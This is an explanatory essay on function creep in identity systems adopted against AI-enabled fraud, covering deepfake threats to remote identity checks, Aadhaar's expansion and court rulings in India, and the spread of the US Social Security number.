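# Function creep in identity systems built to stop AI-enabled fraud and impersonation

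## What function creep is, and why defenses against AI fraud call for identity checks

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a data system beyond the purpose for which people first accepted it. A government or company collects names, numbers, photographs or fingerprints to decide who may use a service, and years later someone else uses the same records for another purpose, such as finding a suspect. In *Digital identity architectures*, a comparison of identity systems from the UK's Alan Turing Institute, Mole, Chalstrey and colleagues (2023) cite the example of Pakistan, where officials linked the national identity system to criminal databases to help investigators.

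Function creep has become a more important concern because generative AI makes impersonation easier. Banks, online platforms, governments and AI companies have responded by asking people to prove who they are, or at least that they are human. These checks rely on identity infrastructure, which includes databases, identifiers, credentials and checking services. Much of this infrastructure also creates surveillance capacity, the ability to find, link or follow people through a system's records, even if no one is using it yet. For example, police may want the log a bank uses to detect deepfakes because it also shows where someone banked on a particular day.

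### Koops's definition and its critics

Hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" before the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in what a data-processing system is supposed to do, one that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The change is transformative because the system becomes different in kind, and imperceptible because each step looks like a little more of the same.

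Koops calls function creep "contestable" because people have not acknowledged the change as a transformation, and so have not had the discussion that a transformation requires. This distinguishes it from innovation, which also extends what a system does. Someone who uses the term therefore claims that the growth was not as smooth as it looked, and demands the debate that people are owed. An operator can respond by holding that debate, and may win it. Koops recommends a similar process of regularly reviewing what a system does and, where it has changed, either defending the change as consistent with the system's purpose or making it more acceptable.

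In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a US research group, Kornweitz thinks this concedes too much. He argues that designers build algorithmic systems to be reusable, so repurposing them is normal, and that treating each instance as an aberration means pretending somebody was in control. His best example involves the UN's World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with the data analytics firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying information to American agencies. According to the programme, Palantir had no access to the personal data. People were in danger even though the system's activity had not changed. Koops's definition does not cover that case, but the notion of surveillance capacity does.

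Kornweitz also doubts the usual legal remedy, purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not serve another. The European Union's data protection law forbids only "incompatible" further uses, a term that is largely open to negotiation, and police and intelligence agencies often have mandates that override the law. Fraud control is especially prone to this kind of reuse. In *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, Carrigan (2015) excerpts a passage from the book *Infoglut* in which Mark Andrejevic points out that the statistical tools for finding fraud can also be used to look for terrorists, which makes reuse "all but irresistible".

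In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen describe a long-standing tendency to treat surveillance technology as something that spreads by its own logic. They contrast this with work that explains creep by what people do, such as users finding new applications for the technology. If people cause creep, then laws, budgets and elections can stop it, and it is worth asking which of them have.

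Another objection is that some extensions are both open and good. A legislature may debate and approve a new use of a register that saves money or lives. Kornweitz himself gives a benign example of reuse, in which researchers repurposed a system that scored patients' health risks and found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Under Koops's definition, an extension that lawmakers openly debate and adopt is hardly creep, because it did not go unnoticed. That seems right, but lawmakers who vote on the tenth small step have not necessarily debated the total change since the first. A lawful, useful extension can also add just as much surveillance capacity as a secretive one.

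### How AI defeats older checks

Identity proofing is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) term for the step in which an applicant supplies evidence of who they are. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set the technical requirements for this step. Remote applicants usually photograph an identity document and then take a selfie. Software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document and runs a liveness test, which checks for signs, such as blinking, that a living person is in front of the camera.

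*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes this as two functions. Face verification takes two images and returns "verified" or "not verified". Liveness detection takes a sequence of images and returns "detected" or "not detected". The system accepts the applicant if both results are positive. An attacker who holds a victim's document can pass both tests by running a face-swapping program on its portrait. The program puts the victim's face on the attacker's live movements, so the face matches and the head turns on request.

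Fooling an identity check does not always take an expensive tool. *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication*, a 2025 study, describes a face swap, made with a freely available program, that passed a liveness test based on blinking and eye movement. The researchers wrote that test themselves, so the result is weak evidence about the better commercial products, but blinking alone is no longer a reliable sign that a real person is on camera.

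Forged documents have become cheap as well. The underground site OnlyFake sold pictures of passports and driving licences for about $15 each, and its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on document forgery. AI's role is less clear. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) found that public image models reproduced the look of a document but not its forensic features, such as the textures left by particular printing methods. Vinogradov suspects that OnlyFake worked mainly from ready-made templates, with AI perhaps adding portraits and signatures. These findings rest on one expert's inspection of models available by late 2025, and later models may do better. A forgery also only has to pass as genuine in a phone photograph,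 not in a laboratory. When Das and colleagues tested publicly available models as detectors on synthetic ID cards new to them, even the strongest missed more than a quarter of the fakes at settings chosen for security.

Showing a forged card or a mask to a camera is a presentation attack. An injection attack bypasses the camera. NIST's glossary applies the term to any case in which an attacker supplies untrusted biometric information or media to a program. Attackers commonly use a virtual camera, which is software that a browser lists beside the real cameras but that plays whatever video the user chooses. The liveness test then receives a clean video of a person who is not in front of the camera.

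*Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a countermeasure that detects virtual cameras without analyzing the image. The researchers, who work for Verigram, a verification company in Kazakhstan, send the camera a series of unusual requests, such as an odd frame height, and time the response. Physical cameras take time to change their settings. In one pair of sessions, a physical camera took more than fifty times as long as a virtual one to switch to a height of 640 pixels. The researchers' models separated real from virtual cameras well, though the tests used the company's own data.

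As facial images become less reliable as proof of identity, defenders collect more data about the device and how its owner handles it, which matters for privacy. European technical standards stress evidence beyond the facial image, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), which studies data from the phone's motion sensors during the selfie.

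Fraudsters were creating synthetic identities before generative AI. They invent a person, often using some real data, and open a credit card in that name to start a credit file. AI now supplies faces and documents for these invented people in bulk. *Generative AI and the Rise of Credential Fraud in Digital Public Infrastructure* (Awudu, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) relays a press account of a fraud ring that used pre-recorded deepfake clips, AI-made documents and stolen data to open hundreds of accounts at a Southeast Asian financial start-up in early 2024. The paper also describes face morphing, which blends two people's features into one enrolment photo so that either can later pass as the person in it.

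Cloned voices can fool both machines and relatives. In *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues at Google (2025) advise against relying on voice as the main proof of identity. They cite a synthetic voice that got through a financial institution's check.

### What the losses amount to

The best official count is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of those, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all losses.

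Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in losses. Business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier, accounted for $30 million, and romance scams for $19 million. People who answered fake calls from a family member in distress reported losing over $5 million. Identity theft, the crime that identity checks most obviously address, accounted for only 460 of the AI-related complaints and $1.6 million in losses.

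In an investment scam, the victim willingly sends money from an account in their own name, so checking the victim's face more carefully would not help. It might help to check the scammer's identity when he opens the account that receives the money or creates the profile that advertises the scheme.

These figures undercount AI-enabled fraud. The FBI notes that many victims don't realise that AI played a part. A synthetic identity also has no owner to file a complaint, and a lender may write off the debt, so $1.6 million is a poor guide to what banks lose through fake customers. Still, most of the harm people report from AI doesn't involve fake customers.

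Some published figures are much larger. Awudu and colleagues quote a 527 percent rise in high-risk synthetic identities in the UK between 2020 and 2023, a figure from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud checks. They also repeat, without a source, a forecast that synthetic identities could cost the country more than £4.2 billion by 2027. For comparison, they put all UK fraud losses in 2023 at £1.17 billion, citing the banking body UK Finance. Das and colleagues cite $27 billion for US identity fraud in 2024 and over $35 billion a year for synthetic identity fraud worldwide. Those estimates cover identity fraud of every sort, with or without AI, so they do not measure the cost of deepfakes.

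### A person, the same person, a named person

When a website checks a user's passport, its operator learns that the user is a person, learns their name, and can recognize them if they return with the same passport. Defending against most types of fraud doesn't require all three pieces of information.

Proof that a user is a person stops bots. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of scripts that submit benefit claims in bulk with stolen data. Personhood credentials aim to limit each person to one account without requiring names, which would also reduce fake followers and reviews. Proof of personhood does little against human scammers. The FBI describes cryptocurrency scams in which criminal groups in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to do the work, and all of these people would pass the check.

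Authentication proves that a user is the same person as before, and it protects existing accounts. An impostor with a cloned voice or a stolen password fails if the bank requires a cryptographic key stored only on the customer's phone. Authentication doesn't require a name either, since a pseudonymous account can have a key. A finance clerk can apply the same idea without special technology by calling the chief executive back on a known number. Authentication fails when a criminal talks the customer into approving the login. The FBI has warned of callers who pose as the bank's support staff, and it counted about 4,700 complaints and $360 million in losses from account takeovers in 2025, with or without AI.

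Requiring proof that a user is a particular named person helps stop people from opening accounts with forged papers, stolen identities or synthetic ones. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules legally require banks to obtain this proof. Lenders need it to collect debts, and after a scam it lets investigators identify the holder of the account that received the money, though that holder may be a hired front with genuine papers. NIST's recommended countermeasures include checking authoritative records, comparing biometrics and consulting death registers. These checks use databases and unique identifiers, so a service that demands names when it only needs to exclude bots builds surveillance capacity without doing more to solve its fraud problem.

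### One bank, two designs

A bank that must know its customer's legal name and is worried about deepfakes can consult a central database. The bank's app takes a selfie and sends it with the customer's national number to the issuer, the body that runs the identity system. The issuer's server compares the selfie with the stored face, returns yes or no, and records the number, the bank and the time in its authentication log.

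The issuer can instead check the customer once and put a signed credential on the customer's phone. From then on, the phone matches its owner's face locally and passes the signed name and birth date to the bank. The bank, as the relying party, verifies the signature with the issuer's published key, so it does not have to contact the issuer.

| Who | Central database | Credential on the phone |
|---|---|---|
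| Bank | Legal name and details, a fresh face image, its own account records | Legal name and details with the issuer's signature, its own account records, no face image |
| Issuer | Which bank the customer used, and when, at every check | That it issued the credential, but not where the customer uses it, unless the phone or bank contacts the issuer each time |
| Police with legal access | One log of every service that uses the system; possibly the name behind an unknown face, if the database allows searches | The issuer's enrolment file and the bank's records, by separate requests; the phone's contents, if they can unlock it |

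The bank knows nearly as much either way, because the law requires it to. The difference is in how much the issuer can see, and through the issuer, the police. Mole and colleagues point out that authentication logs alone reveal who is using an identity, for what, when and where, and that using a single number or biometric template across many services makes it easy to join databases. An operator can promise not to look at the log, or delete it every week, but whether a centralised system protects privacy is, in their words, "a policy choice", and a later operator can choose differently.

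The phone design can also expose users' data. Woodruff and colleagues warn that if the phone contacts a government server each time someone shows a credential, it could reveal that person's internet address and device details. If the credential carries the same signature or time stamp each time, a bank and an issuer can pool their records and match them. Preventing this requires making uses of the credential unlinkable, for instance by issuing one-time versions, but that makes it harder to recognise a returning customer.

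Neither design is clearly better at stopping fraud. The central check defeats a forged card because it compares the face with the register's portrait rather than the card's. It can also catch a person who enrols twice. But the selfie still arrives through a camera path that an attacker can replace, so an injected face swap may pass the central check just as it passed the bank's. An industry specialist in Biometric Update's *injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* argues for replacing camera evidence with cryptographically signed identity data, which is what the phone supplies. The phone design is then weakest at enrolment and recovery. A fraudster who gets a credential issued in a false name, or persuades the issuer to replace a "lost" phone, has a credential that is very hard to tell from a legitimate one. Central systems are also easier to correct,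 and they give customers a clear authority to appeal to when something goes wrong.

### Four kinds of expansion

If the bank picks the central database, the system can take on new purposes, as when the tax office starts to search the log for undeclared accounts. It can gain new users, such as the police, other companies or a foreign agency. It can also collect new kinds of data, and countermeasures to injection attacks already add device tests and motion readings. Finally, it can go from voluntary to compulsory, perhaps because the bank offers the face check as the quick option and later removes the slow one.

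These often come together, but they call for different limits. A rule on purposes does not restrain an agency that the law exempts from it, and a strict list of users does little to help someone who cannot refuse to enrol. Enrolment can also be compulsory without any function creep. Mexico made biometrics mandatory in 2012, citing bureaucratic inefficiency and personal safety, and Mole and colleagues class that as surveillance intended from the start.

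Keeping the credential on the user's phone makes the first two kinds harder, because there need not be a central log of its use for anyone to repurpose or share. It doesn't protect against compulsion and may even encourage it, since a check that costs a website little and discloses little is easy to demand everywhere. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge critics who hold that proving age online adds substantial risk compared with showing a card in person, even when the credential reveals only the minimum.

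## India's Aadhaar: from welfare payments to private companies

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Indian government issues to residents and ties to their fingerprints, irises and faces. The government introduced it so that welfare payments would reach the right people. Banks and phone companies now use it too, and since 2025 hotels and online shops can apply to do so. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, had issued 1.29 billion numbers by March 2021, according to an audit by India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021). Aadhaar applies the central-database design to a whole country, so it is a good test of whether a court can limit such a database to its original purpose.

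### Enrolment, authentication and the log

To enrol, a person gives their name, date of birth, gender, address, ten fingerprints, scans of both irises and a photograph. An enrolment agency, which may be a private contractor, sends these to UIDAI's central database. UIDAI's software compares the written details with existing records, then compares the fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled. If one vendor's matching system finds a duplicate, a second vendor's system checks it, and staff can review the case before UIDAI rejects the application. An applicant who passes gets a random number that UIDAI will never assign to anyone else.

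UIDAI told the CAG that this duplicate check is 99.9 percent accurate. By November 2019 it had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate numbers, roughly one in every 2,600 issued. That figure includes only the duplicates it found, and at the Bengaluru office residents reported thousands of them. Children under five skip the biometric check because UIDAI links their numbers to a parent's instead. The auditors also found that UIDAI relied on applicants' own statements that they lived in India, and that it could not say how many records from before mid-2016 lacked supporting documents. An Aadhaar number is therefore better evidence that someone has enrolled only once than that their details are correct.

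When the holder later asks for a service, the provider sends UIDAI the number with a fingerprint, iris scan, face image, one-time code or personal details. UIDAI compares these with that one person's record and answers yes or no. In a fuller service called e-KYC, it instead returns a digitally signed copy of the holder's identity details.

UIDAI's authentication log records each request. In *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), the main ruling on Aadhaar, the Supreme Court of India accepted that an entry shows which organisation and device made the request, but not the location, internet address or purpose. The Aadhaar Act forbids UIDAI to record the purpose, but the purpose is not hard to guess if the entry names a lender.

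### Savings and exclusion

Aadhaar was originally justified as a way to stop an older kind of fraud, in which officials and shopkeepers could claim subsidised grain, fuel or wages in the names of people who were dead, invented or listed twice. A number that each person can get only once should remove those names from the lists. In April 2025 the government publicised an estimate that paying benefits directly to recipients had saved 3.48 trillion rupees by preventing such losses. UIDAI's spending from 2009 to March 2021 totals about 129 billion rupees in the CAG's figures. Even if the estimate were nearly ten times too high, the savings would have exceeded that spending.

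It is harder to say how much of the saving Aadhaar caused, because direct payments, tidier beneficiary lists and lower prices all cut subsidy bills. In a 2016 review of cooking-gas subsidies, the national auditor attributed more than nine-tenths of the drop in spending to lower subsidy rates, which had fallen with the oil price. Identity checks also don't stop a shopkeeper from authenticating the right customer and handing over less grain than he records.

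The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested this with a randomised trial in Jharkhand state. Requiring biometric authentication at ration shops did not by itself reduce leakage, and recipients who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number lost about a tenth of their benefits. Leakage later fell substantially when the state began using the transaction records to decide how much grain to send, though recipients lost benefits then too. In earlier work in Andhra Pradesh, the same economists had found that a separate system of biometric smartcards made wage and pension payments faster and less corrupt. Biometrics can therefore reduce corruption, but in Jharkhand the gains came only when officials used records of who collected what, and such records also create the capacity for surveillance.

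Authentication fails often. The CAG cites a government survey that put failure rates for 2016–17 at an estimated 49 percent in Jharkhand and 6 percent in Gujarat. UIDAI said that 74 to 76 percent of fingerprint transactions succeeded in 2019–20, but did not show the auditors the basis for this figure. People can try again, so a failed attempt does not always mean a lost ration. Still, the Supreme Court's majority relied on a UIDAI figure of 99.76 percent biometric accuracy when it rejected the argument that Aadhaar excluded the poor. That figure seems a poor guide to how well authentication works for labourers with worn fingerprints in village shops. The court did, however, require officials to accept other proof of identity when authentication fails.

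### Tax returns, phones and bank accounts

Officials approved the project in 2006 under the title "Unique ID for BPL families", meaning families below the poverty line. According to the CAG, the government created UIDAI by executive order in 2009, and UIDAI issued the first number in September 2010. Parliament did not pass a law to govern the system until March 2016, when UIDAI had already issued almost a billion numbers and its database held most of the population.

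The Supreme Court restricted compulsory linking of Aadhaar to benefits while it waited for a larger bench to decide whether Indians had a constitutional right to privacy, according to a case note by Inforrm (2017), a media-law blog. In a later hearing, which Supreme Today reproduces in part, the petitioners argued that the court's interim orders allowed the use of Aadhaar cards in only six schemes.

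The big extensions came in 2017. Parliament voted through the Finance Act, which made Aadhaar compulsory for filing tax returns and getting a tax number. The Supreme Court upheld this in June 2017 with some qualifications, as PRS Legislative Research explained in Legally India's *Overview of the Legal Issues around Aadhaar*. In March the telecommunications department told phone companies, in a circular rather than through legislation, to re-verify every existing subscriber through e-KYC. Phones registered in false names are useful to criminals, and China and South Korea have turned to face checks to address the same problem. Later in the year the government made Aadhaar compulsory for bank accounts by amending its money-laundering rules.

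The CAG calculates that UIDAI carried out 6.37 billion e-KYC checks between September 2016 and March 2019, 5.98 billion of them (94 percent) for phone companies and banks. The auditors raised this because UIDAI had lost public revenue by providing the service free. It is also a clear case of function creep, and the largest step towards it was a circular. A system that began as a project for poor families was sending out identity records almost entirely for phone companies and banks.

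### What the Supreme Court allowed in 2018

In August 2017 nine judges held that the constitution protects privacy. The government can restrict it only through a law, for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means. In September 2018 five judges applied that test to Aadhaar and upheld the Act by four to one.

The Supreme Court majority let the government require Aadhaar for subsidies and benefits because it considered delivering food and income accurately to poor people a legitimate aim that justified a small intrusion. To keep the category from growing, it limited benefits to welfare paid from central government funds. This excluded civil servants' pensions, because pensioners have earned them, and school admission, because children have a right to education. The majority upheld the requirement for tax returns but struck down compulsory linking to bank accounts. It also struck down the phone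 circular, which failed the first step of its test because no law authorized it.

Section 57 of the Act had allowed the state, or "any body corporate or person", to use Aadhaar to establish someone's identity for any purpose, under a law or a contract. The majority struck down the part that let companies authenticate people under a contract. It held that a contract is not a law, and added that such authentication would enable "commercial exploitation" of people's biometric and personal information.

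The court also limited how long UIDAI could keep authentication data. The agency's 2016 rules had it keep the data for six months and then archive them for another five years. The judges could find no reason for the archive and held that UIDAI must delete the data after six months, unless a court or a pending dispute required them. Deletion is a stronger protection than restricting access, since nobody can search a deleted record. Even so, at the current rate of about 100 million authentications a day, six months of logs would contain around 18 billion entries.

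The majority held that UIDAI could disclose identity details or logs under a judge's order, but only after the person concerned had a chance to object. It accepted that national security could justify disclosure without such an order, but would not leave that decision to a joint secretary (a senior civil servant). It asked Parliament to give the decision to a higher-ranking officer, preferably together with a judicial officer. Parliament's 2019 amendment raised the required rank to secretary but did not add a judicial officer.

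Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, who dissented, would have struck down the whole Act. The majority relied on information staying in separate "silos" and on the law's prohibition on merging them. Chandrachud's view was that an Aadhaar number in every database becomes "a bridge across discreet data silos", according to the summary in the People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others*. Anyone who could see several of those databases could then reconstruct a person's life. Both descriptions may be right, because the majority was describing what UIDAI can see, while Chandrachud was describing what everyone else can see. Limiting UIDAI's log does not affect the copies of the number that banks, tax offices and phone companies hold.

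### Private companies return

The government relaxed the ban on the two largest private uses within a year. In March 2019 it issued an ordinance allowing people to use Aadhaar voluntarily to get a SIM card or open a bank account, and Parliament turned the ordinance into an Act in July. The Act also wrote some of the court's protections into law. For example, a child who has an Aadhaar number can have it cancelled within six months of turning 18, as the CAG notes.

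The judgment did change behaviour, though. E-KYC checks fell from 3.85 billion in the year to March 2018 to 0.89 billion in the year to March 2020, according to the CAG, while simple yes-or-no authentications fell only slightly. Some of the fall in e-KYC would have happened anyway, since phone companies needed to re-verify their old customers only once and UIDAI began charging 20 rupees per e-KYC check in March 2019. But the end of compulsory linking probably explains a good part of it, and the number of e-KYC checks was still far below its peak in the year to March 2021.

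On 31 January 2025 the government amended its "good governance" rules of 2020 to let any private entity propose a use of Aadhaar authentication. ThePrint's *Govt amends norms to restore Aadhaar verification process for private entities* (2025) describes the procedure. The company explains to a relevant ministry how its proposal serves one of the listed purposes and the "interest of state". If the ministry agrees, UIDAI examines the application, the electronics and IT ministry approves it, and the first ministry publishes the authorisation. The government named e-commerce, travel, hospitality and health as sectors that would benefit, and argued that both sides of a transaction could trust it more.

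The rules extended private use of Aadhaar, which was already common. In March 2021, 121 of the 164 organisations that could send UIDAI yes-or-no requests were outside government. In a 2022 circular, *Usage of Aadhaar*, UIDAI told requesting entities that private organisations could fill that role. Since 2025, a company no longer needs to belong to a particular regulated industry, such as banking, to qualify.

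### Whether the 2025 rules defeat the judgment

Critics say the government has used regulations to restore what the court struck from the statute. The government replies that use is voluntary and that officials approve each case.

Whether the 2025 rules are consistent with the court's ruling on Section 57 depends on why the court objected to that section. The majority condemned it for letting companies seek authentication, "that too on the basis of a contract". If the majority objected to private use itself, the 2025 rules revive the problem. If it objected only to private use with no legal basis beyond a contract, rules made under an Act of Parliament may cure the defect. Justice Ashok Bhushan, who agreed with the majority on the result, objected specifically to the contract route, which supports the second reading. The majority's concern about commercial exploitation supports the first,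 because a hotel that uses Aadhaar with a ministry's approval still collects identity data for business reasons.

The promise that use is voluntary helps because it requires companies to accept other documents. But the court observed that enrolment, also formally voluntary, "virtually becomes compulsory" for people who need benefits. A traveller at a reception desk at midnight may also not feel free to insist on the slower option. Use will be voluntary in practice only if someone checks that the alternatives exist and work.

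Case-by-case approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because almost any business could probably claim one of the listed purposes, which include "ease of living" and "enablement of innovation and the spread of knowledge". In a generally favourable note on Mondaq about the rules, the law firm Khaitan & Co calls the criteria ambiguous and rather subjective.

UIDAI's record of vetting organisations that want access to Aadhaar is not reassuring. The CAG found that by October 2020 UIDAI had not independently verified the infrastructure of any applicant, though it did read reports from outside security auditors and promised to improve. UIDAI also earns fees from authentication and wants more of it. In September 2026 its chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, said it was preparing for 250 to 300 million authentications a day, up from about 100 million (IANS, *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for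 300 million daily authentications*, 2026). He said over 600 entities use Aadhaar.

The rules probably satisfy the court's demand for a law, but they weaken the limit that the law was meant to impose. The court had said that any new law allowing wider use would itself face judicial scrutiny. Officials can now extend the system one approval at a time, and nobody has to justify the overall expansion. The parts of the judgment that depended less on official discretion have held up better, and the government has not restored the compulsory linking of phones and bank accounts to Aadhaar.

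### Police and the fingerprints

The Act is strictest about fingerprints and iris scans, which it calls core biometric information. UIDAI may not share these with anyone for any reason, or use them for anything except issuing Aadhaar numbers and authenticating people.

Investigators sought Aadhaar biometrics even before the Aadhaar Act existed. During a Central Bureau of Investigation inquiry into a child rape case in Goa, a local court ordered UIDAI to hand over the biometrics of everyone enrolled in the state. UIDAI challenged the order, and in March 2014 the Supreme Court forbade it to transfer anyone's biometrics to another agency without that person's written consent. In 2022 the Delhi police asked the Delhi High Court to make UIDAI compare its records with fingerprints and a photograph from a robbery and murder. UIDAI opposed this too, arguing that the law prohibits sharing, that it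 does not collect fingerprints to forensic standards, and that its authentication system compares a person only with their own record.

The last argument is true of authentication but not of enrolment, when UIDAI compares each newcomer with everyone in the database. UIDAI therefore already has the basic means to search for a print from a crime scene, though the search might work badly because a smudged print is harder to match than ten clean ones. In both cases the operator wanted to keep the police out, which made the bar on police access much easier to defend. A future UIDAI might not want to, and Parliament could amend the Act. Photographs are also less protected than fingerprints, because the Act's definition of core biometrics excludes them unless regulations add them. This distinction makes less sense now that software is better at recognising faces.

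Individuals have difficulty finding out whether officials have looked at their data. In *Janani vs Unique Identification Authority of India*, a case before the Central Information Commission, the appellant had asked whether any official or agency had requested or received data linked to their Aadhaar number. UIDAI's appeals officer replied that answering would mean searching a database of over 20 billion entries, which was a disproportionate use of public resources. UIDAI later told the commission that its records held no such information, and the commission rejected the appeal in October 2026. Aadhaar holders can see online when a bank checked their identity, as part of their authentication history, but the appellant also wanted to know about access by UIDAI's own staff.

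### Fraud defences in 2025 and 2026

Face authentication, which UIDAI was still testing when the auditors visited, is now part of India's response to remote fraud. In September 2026 UIDAI released a software kit that lets customers complete a face check inside a bank's or company's own app, as Macdonald (2026) reported in *UIDAI expands Aadhaar face authentication with native SDK, developer sandbox*. According to the Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK* (2026), banks can run the verification on their own servers, which reduces the load on UIDAI and helps Indians overseas, who had struggled with location restrictions. It also means that private companies handle more of the face data. The 2016 rules forbade requesting entities to store biometrics from an authentication, and such a rule is harder to enforce across hundreds of companies' servers than in a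 single data centre.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents* that Mishra also expects people to delegate authentication to AI agents, and that he described selective sharing of personal data as part of the plan. Selective sharing would let a company learn one fact about a customer without receiving the whole record. If it replaced e-KYC for ordinary purchases, private companies would hold less identity data, even as the number of checks went up.

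On 28 November 2025, India's telecommunications department ordered manufacturers to preinstall Sanchar Saathi, a government app for reporting fraudulent calls, blocking stolen phones and finding connections taken out in the user's name. The order covered new phones and, through software updates, phones already in the shops. The department said it needed the app to fight fraud and phones with cloned serial numbers. Opposition politicians and privacy groups called it a surveillance tool, and Apple reportedly planned not to comply. Political resistance led the government to withdraw the order on 3 December, before any phone maker had to install the app, which remained available to anyone who wanted it. This was India's quickest reversal; the 2017 phone-linking circular had stood for 18 months before the Supreme Court quashed it, and companies had run billions of checks by then.

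Courts have also continued to restrain extensions. The Delhi High Court stayed an order that made Aadhaar-based attendance compulsory for public prosecutors, Jha reported in *Delhi High Court stays order making Aadhaar biometric attendance mandatory*. On 27 November 2026 the same court dealt with a case much closer to AI fraud. A petitioner complained that the lender Bajaj Finance and two sister companies used AI cameras to capture and profile people who walked into their branches and dealers' shops. Justice Jasmeet Singh let the companies keep using facial recognition for KYC but barred them from using the data for anything else or sharing it with anyone, including other companies in the group, Jha reported in *Delhi High Court bars Bajaj Finance from using AI-facial recognition cameras*.

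Singh said that profiling customers by matching their faces with Aadhaar-sourced data raised a serious privacy question. Companies usually cite the spread of AI-based fraud as a reason to collect more data, but Singh cited it as a reason to protect the petitioner's privacy. His reasoning makes sense, since a leaked collection of faces and names would be useful to someone making deepfakes. But the order binds only three companies. Singh left it to another bench to consider the broader question of whether the central bank should forbid lenders like Bajaj to collect facial biometrics this way without express consent.

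A petition before the Supreme Court challenges another expansion of Aadhaar, in what people take the number to prove. The petitioner wants it to count only as proof of identity, not of citizenship, domicile, address or date of birth. In June 2026, the court asked the central and state governments to respond (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Seeks Centre, States' Response On Plea Against Using Aadhaar Card*). It also asked the Election Commission, because the case touches on voter registration (Roy, *Supreme Court seeks Centre, ECI response on plea*). The auditors' findings support the petitioner. Aadhaar does not confer citizenship, and UIDAI never checked whether applicants were residents, so an election official who accepts the number as proof of either is relying on something nobody verified.

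## The US Social Security number and the merging of federal records

The United States has no national identity card, but since 2025 its government has used a pension number to check whether voters are citizens, the same use that worries the petitioner in India. The Social Security Board began issuing the nine-digit number in November 1936 to track workers' earnings and calculate their pensions. By the end of 2008 its successor, the Social Security Administration (SSA), had issued over 450 million, according to *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), the agency's own history. Unlike Aadhaar, the number is not linked to a fingerprint or photograph. Congress passed laws against pooling federal records decades before 2025, so recent events test how well such laws restrain a government that wants to pool them.

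### How a pension number became a general one

President Roosevelt (1943) made the first extension in *Executive Order 9397*, which told federal agencies to use the Social Security number for any new system of permanent account numbers for individuals, and to keep the information confidential. About 70 million people already had a Social Security number, and the order's preamble cites "economy and orderly administration" as the reason to avoid creating more systems.

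Federal agencies were slow to comply with the requirement to use Social Security numbers until computers made a shared number useful. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adopted the number for tax in 1962, followed by Medicare in 1965 and the military in 1969. A 1970 law required banks to collect it from all customers. Credit bureaus used it to match reports from different lenders about the same person. No general federal law stops a business from asking for it.

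In 1971 an SSA task force proposed that the agency do nothing to promote the number as an identifier, and in 1973 a report by the SSA's parent department concluded that a national identifier was undesirable and that the Social Security number was unsuitable as one. According to the SSA's chronology, Congress nevertheless added uses for the number, including student loans, blood donation, jury selection and divorce decrees, in 14 of the 23 years from 1975 to 1997. The number fits Koops's definition of function creep well because Congress voted publicly on one small use at a time but never on whether the country should have a national identifier.

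The number has also prevented fraud. In 1986 Congress required taxpayers to give a Social Security number for each dependant over the age of five. On the next year's returns, Americans claimed about seven million fewer dependants, a drop of roughly a tenth. Some of those dropped were real children, such as those whom two divorced parents had both been claiming, but the gain was still large for such a small change to the form.

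### A name that doubles as a password

A person's employer, doctor and tax office all need their Social Security number to tell them apart from other people. A bank that asks a caller for the last four digits is treating the same number as a secret. A number that people have to hand out for identification can't also work well for authentication, which depends on keeping it secret.

The SSA never meant the card to prove identity. Until the 1970s it issued numbers on the applicant's word alone. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer began putting a sample card in its wallets. The card showed the real number of an executive's secretary, and many buyers adopted that number as their own. In 1943, the peak year, 5,755 people were using it.

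By 2004 the full number appeared on about 42 million Medicare cards and in public records in 41 states. Thieves could also guess numbers, because the first digits depended on where the SSA had issued them. In 2009 the researchers Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross used public data to predict the first five digits for 44 percent of a sample of deceased Americans born between 1989 and 2003. The SSA has assigned numbers randomly since 2011. Victims of theft can rarely get a new number, and if they do, their old records stay under the old one.

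The number is also the usual starting point for a synthetic identity, in which a criminal attaches a real number, often a child's, to an invented name. In 2018 Congress told the SSA to let banks check electronically, with the customer's consent, whether a name, birth date and number belong together. The SSA answers yes or no. This detects invented names while disclosing very little, but it doesn't stop a thief who has a real victim's name, birth date and number.

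In 2008 President George W. Bush made federal use of the Social Security number optional, and Medicare later removed it from its cards. These steps made the number harder to steal but did little to reduce surveillance capacity, because agencies could still use it to link their databases.

### Census secrecy and its suspension in 1942

The oldest limit on federal records protects the census. In 1936 the Social Security Board asked the Census Bureau to help register workers. The bureau declined, citing legal restrictions and its promise to the public to use census answers only for statistics.

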